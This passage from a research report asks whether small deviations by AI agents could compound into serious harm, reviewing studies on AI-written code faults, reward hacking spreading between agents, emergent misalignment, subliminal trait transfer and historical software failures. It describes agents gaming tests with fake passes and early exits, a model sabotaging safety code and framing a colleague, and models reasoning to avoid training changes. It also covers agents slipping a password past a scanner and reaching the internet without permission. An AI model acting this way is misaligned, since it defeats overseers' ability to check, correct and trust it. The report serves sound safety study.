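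Jedlička also does not expect adaptation to be peaceful. People act on what they believe is coming, as when customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Fear of very powerful AI could set off major social conflict before anyone had built it, even if agents' small deviations never added up to serious harm.

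## Does the evidence show small deviations growing?

No published case shows small, unnoticed deviations by AI agents growing into serious harm. Parts of that progression have some support, but its quality varies. Some comes from events on real systems, some only from experiments, and some from analogies with older software.

| Route to harm | Observed on real systems | Shown in experiments | Argued by analogy |
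|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Minor faults pile up in AI-written code | None | The Post Office's Horizon system |
| Shared faults | Copies of one model joined the same attack | Different models make the same errors | Horizon |
| Combination | A model split up a password to get it past a scanner | None | Knight Capital |
| Spread | Agents drew others into an attack through shared notes | Cheating passes between agents and, less reliably, leads to wider misbehaviour | None |
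| Relaxed review | Many users bypass permission checks | Testers refuse fewer dangerous commands as a session goes on | None |

The events on real systems either did little damage or came to light before they could build up for long.

### Faults in AI-written code

Claude made over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's report on the company's October securities filing. A year earlier, Google and Microsoft each disclosed that AI wrote more than 20% of their new code. At that scale, even a low fault rate produces many faults.

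Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, examined 302,579 changes that five AI coding assistants made to 6,299 public projects. They ran fault-checking programs on the code before and after each change, then checked whether the new faults were still in the project's latest version.

About 9% of the changes introduced at least one fault, for a total of 484,366. Most (89%) were "code smells", which make code harder to maintain but usually don't stop it working. Another 6% could make a program fail, and 5% were security weaknesses. The assistants removed slightly more code smells than they added, but introduced about 1.5 times as many security weaknesses as they fixed.

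Liu and colleagues found that 22.7% of the faults they could track were still present. The share was similar for faults less than three months old (21.3%) and those more than nine months old (22.8%), which suggests that developers remove most faults early or not at all.

The number of surviving faults rose from a few hundred in early 2025 to over 100,000 by February 2026. More than half of the tracked faults were under three months old, so the rise mostly reflects how much more code the assistants were writing. It is not evidence that faults caused other faults. The study had no human code for comparison, and about 14% of the faults in a hand-checked sample were false alarms.

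### Is it worse than human code?

Studies that compare agents' code changes with people's mostly find little difference. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that the two led to bugs at generally similar rates, and that the agents' rate fell over time. In *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), developers reversed 10.5% of Claude Code's changes within 90 days, compared with 11.5% of people's, a gap that could easily be chance. But 9.5% of Claude Code's changes contained a possible security weakness, roughly twice the human rate.

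*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) also had mixed results. Developers reversed changes by one agent, OpenHands, 34% more often than human changes. Yet when a person fixed a bug in a file, OpenHands and two other agents, Claude Code and Aider, had made the previous change to that file less often than their share of all changes would predict.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) tested whether hurried review at one company was letting more faults through. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix in the week after an AI-written change than after other changes. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, so they seem to have been busier in general. The study calls this result suggestive because it could not link fixes to particular files.

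According to *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), human developers make 87.7% of the later changes to agents' code, and the data do not show that this code needs more defect fixes. The study also found that many conclusions about how long agents' code lasts depend on how researchers measure it.

Agents correct some errors before anyone else can see them. *Between the Commits* (2026) examined the session transcripts for a program written entirely by Claude. In 15 of 105 code-writing steps, Claude made an error and fixed it before saving the code to the project's history. Eight of these errors were in the tests, four were in the program itself, and three were tests that Claude forgot to update. The count leaves out any errors that Claude never found, so it doesn't show what share of its errors Claude catches.

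This is good evidence that agents aren't adding large numbers of obvious faults to projects, but weaker evidence about subtle faults, since nobody reverses or fixes a fault they haven't noticed. Fault-checking programs can find unnoticed faults, but only of kinds that someone has already described. None of these studies measured how often one fault leads to another, so R, the average number of further deviations each deviation causes, is unknown for real software.

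### Cheating that passes between agents

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) estimated R in the laboratory in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*. They trained two small models to cheat on programming tests. One mostly added a settings file that made failed tests appear as passes. The other ended the test program early with a signal indicating success.

The researchers then gave each cheat's work to other agents as examples from a teammate. The examples came from different tasks, and all had passed the faulty tests. With ten examples of the settings-file trick, the share of new solutions that cheated varied enormously:

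| Agent that saw the examples | Solutions that cheated |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% |

The early-exit trick spread much less, probably because it looks unrelated to solving the task, whereas a settings file looks like an ordinary part of the test setup. An agent with a low score could still cheat. When GPT-5.5 failed a task at first and could try again, it went on to cheat in about a quarter of those cases.

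Hu and colleagues tested whether cheating would outlast its source by building chains in which each agent learned from the previous agent's passing work. Honest solutions diluted the cheating over the full set of tasks, but it often persisted on hard tasks and grew in Gemini 3.1 Pro's early-exit chains. The code in these chains also gained comments that justified the trick more and more persuasively.

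Their formula explains why difficulty matters. Suppose a small share x of the passing solutions are cheats, and each agent sees k of them. The chance that it sees one cheat is about k × x. Let θ be the chance that an agent who sees exactly one cheat copies it successfully, and u the chance that an agent who sees none solves the task. The share of cheats in the next round is then about k × x × θ / u, so

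R = k × θ / u

With five examples and a 5% chance of copying, R is 0.31 if agents solve 80% of tasks honestly, and cheating dies out. If they solve only 20%, R is 1.25 and cheating grows.

Asking agents to check their own work reduced cheating in every agent tested, though most still cheated sometimes. Having a separate agent review the work reduced cheating further, in several cases to almost nothing, but even the best reviewers rejected some honest solutions. Reviewers accepted more cheating solutions when they could see that the code had passed the faulty tests.

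The experiment's set-up made it easy for cheating to spread. The tests had known loopholes, the examples came from a model trained to exploit them, and the other agents had reason to treat those examples as good work. The researchers had to train that model in two steps, first on documents about the tests and then by reward, because its cheating hardly spread with either step alone. So the experiment shows that cheating can spread between commercial models, but not how often it does in a company's ordinary projects.

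### From cheating to wider misbehaviour

A small deviation could also spread inside a model if learning to cheat on tests made it behave worse elsewhere. Anthropic's MacDiarmid and colleagues reported this effect in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat, then used reinforcement learning to train it on real coding tasks where the cheats worked. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. When asked to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the code about 12% of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable on these tasks prevented most of the wider misbehaviour, apparently because the model no longer learned to associate cheating with being bad.

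Outsiders can't repeat that experiment exactly, because Anthropic's models and training tasks are private. Golechha, Black and Bloom tried to reproduce it at AISI with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Their models learned to cheat fairly consistently, but the wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. In the runs they tabulated, the average rate of misbehaviour across several tests was between 2.3% and 14.8%. Much of it came from a single test that gave the model a chance to frame a colleague, which one model did 71% of the time.

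Some of the misbehaviour may have come from reading about cheating rather than practising it. Two of the four models scored worse after reading documents about cheating, before any reinforcement learning. Anthropic had not seen this in its own model. When Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b learned to cheat on more varied coding tasks without first reading such documents, they cheated often but showed almost no wider misbehaviour.

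Cheating can therefore lead to worse behaviour under some training conditions, but nobody yet knows which ones. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, and notes that the debate currently relies mostly on qualitative arguments.

### Traits passed through unrelated data

Developers often train one model on another's output, and they can filter out anything objectionable first. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues found that filtering may not be enough, because a model can pass on a trait through data unrelated to that trait. They called this effect subliminal learning.

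van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment. They told a "teacher" model to love a particular animal, then had it continue lists of random numbers. After filtering out anything except numbers, they trained a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on 10,000 of these lists. The student often came to name the teacher's favourite animal as its own.

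Another test used politicians. Donald Trump was named in about 0.06% of answers from a Qwen student model that had learned from an ordinary teacher, and in about 78% from one whose teacher had been told to favour him. Inspecting the data would hardly have helped, because a program trained to distinguish number lists carrying a hidden preference from ordinary ones did little better than chance.

The effect was weaker in Google's Gemma and almost absent in the French model Ministral. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) consider it fragile. It appeared when they trained a small add-on to the model, using a common, low-compute method called LoRA, but disappeared when they retrained the whole model. It also depended on the student's standing instructions. One student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when those instructions matched the ones used in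 training and in 13% without them, compared with 9% before training.

By contrast, *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found the effect in all eight new tasks it tested, though it also presents a method that prevents the transfer without harming performance. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students can also pick up related traits, so testing only for the teacher's trait could miss part of what they learned.

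For agents, the worry is that a habit such as skipping tests could pass from one generation of models to the next through data that looks clean. These experiments suggest that this is possible in principle. But most of them concern deliberately planted preferences, and they don't show that a developer's full training process would pass on a small deviation.

### Models that reason about their own training

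Training normally helps to correct bad habits, but a model that understood this might try to protect its habits. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) report signs of such understanding in transcripts they read for Apollo Research. GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned that a bad action could be reinforced and make similar actions more likely later, and took this into account when deciding what to do. It did this without being prompted, in tasks that didn't mention training.

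OpenAI has described similar reasoning in an internal model during training. The model sometimes avoided behaviour that training might reinforce, and sometimes considered the risk and went ahead anyway. It also sometimes generated requests for its output to be left out of training.

In these examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developers wanted, which is more reassuring than if it had been protecting other goals. Højmark and Newman warn that a model could use the same reasoning to preserve bad goals. They give no evidence that the reasoning changed a later model, so the examples support one step in the argument but don't test the rest. Their best guess is that the reasoning grew out of models' habit of working out what their graders reward.

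### Do different models make the same errors?

Using models from several companies may not protect an organisation from shared faults. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared errors by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The errors of each pair of models had a correlation of 0.74 to 0.82, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Human forecasters typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3.

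With an average correlation of 0.77, the formula for related sessions gives

3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77) ≈ 1.2

Asking all three models therefore gives about as much information as asking 1.2 independent ones. Three people with a correlation of 0.2 would give about as much as 2.1 independent people. This comparison is rough because the human figures come from other research.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models made more similar errors when they shared a developer or underlying design, and when they were more accurate. Better models may therefore fail less often but in more similar ways. Both studies measured wrong answers, not unauthorised actions, and GPT-4o is now an old model. Even so, they give reason to doubt that a second company's model would catch most of what the first one misses.

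### Knight Capital and Horizon

Older software has caused serious harm by two of these routes. On 1 August 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order of 2013 traces the loss to a series of small lapses:

1. Knight had left an old trading function in its software, although it had stopped using it in 2003.
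2. In 2005 it moved the code that told this function when an order was complete, and didn't test the function again.
3. In 2012 its programmers reused the old function's on-switch for a new one.
4. A technician copied the new software to seven of eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error in the old function, but nobody acted on them. When trading opened, the eighth server ran the old function, which kept buying and selling because it no longer detected when an order was complete. While trying to stop the losses, staff removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made things worse.

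Each lapse was harmless until the others were in place, so this is a good example of lapses causing harm in combination. The comparison with AI agents is limited because people made the lapses, the program followed fixed instructions, and everyone could see within minutes that something was badly wrong.

The harm from Horizon, an accounting system that the UK Post Office introduced in its branches from 1999, developed over years. Self-employed sub-postmasters ran many of the branches, and their contracts could make them repay missing money. Faults in Horizon made accounts show shortfalls that didn't exist. The Post Office treated these as theft or false accounting, and by 2015 courts had convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon's figures. Others lost their savings or businesses. In 2019 the High Court found that the software's faults could cause such shortfalls, and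 in 2024 Parliament overturned hundreds of the convictions.

Sub-postmasters have said that helpline staff told them nobody else was having problems. Each saw the errors in one branch, much like the firms with the faulty billing agent, while the Post Office and Fujitsu, which supplied the system, could see errors in many branches. So small errors can add up to great harm even when the victims notice every one, if the people who could connect the errors don't believe them.

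That is also the comparison's main limit. The Post Office chose to prosecute and kept defending Horizon after the warnings. Better software would have prevented the shortfalls, but a fairer investigation would also have prevented most of the convictions. Neither case shows how likely AI agents are to cause similar harm. Unlike these fixed programs, agents can sometimes notice their own errors, but they also behave less predictably, so their faults may be harder to reproduce and prove.

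### Overreach without a lasting aim

Anthropic and OpenAI both find that when agents overstep, they are mostly trying to finish the task they were given rather than pursue goals of their own. OpenAI also studied a model that reasoned at length about tests and rewards, and found no case in which the model took on a malicious character, even when it misbehaved.

Whether small deviations grow depends partly on the agent's aim. An agent that aims only to finish its task has no reason to keep deviating once the task is done. If it skips a test, it isn't preparing for anything later. An agent with a lasting aim, however, could make each deviation build on the last and hide them all.

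But deviations can add up without a common aim if training pushes thousands of agents to skip inconvenient tests. The developers' finding is therefore better evidence that agents aren't deliberately building up deviations than that deviations aren't adding up or that agents don't share faults. It also relies partly on models' written reasoning, which can leave out a motive.

### The closest known case

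The Hugging Face break-in comes closest to the full path. Misbehaviour really did spread from agent to agent there, and it caused substantial harm.

But OpenAI's staff had seen the agents' message boards weeks before, so the early deviations were noticed. They also weren't all small, since some agents had already reached the internet without permission. The company failed to act on what it knew, so the case is more like Knight's unread emails than a slow build-up that nobody could see.

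The lack of a complete case is stronger evidence against combination and spread than against addition. Combination and spread can cause damage within days, and several organisations have now searched their records for break-ins. Addition can take much longer. The High Court ruled on Horizon's faults about 20 years after the Post Office introduced it, while the number of AI-written changes in the public projects that Liu and colleagues studied began to rise sharply only in mid-2025. A search for break-ins would also miss a billing error.
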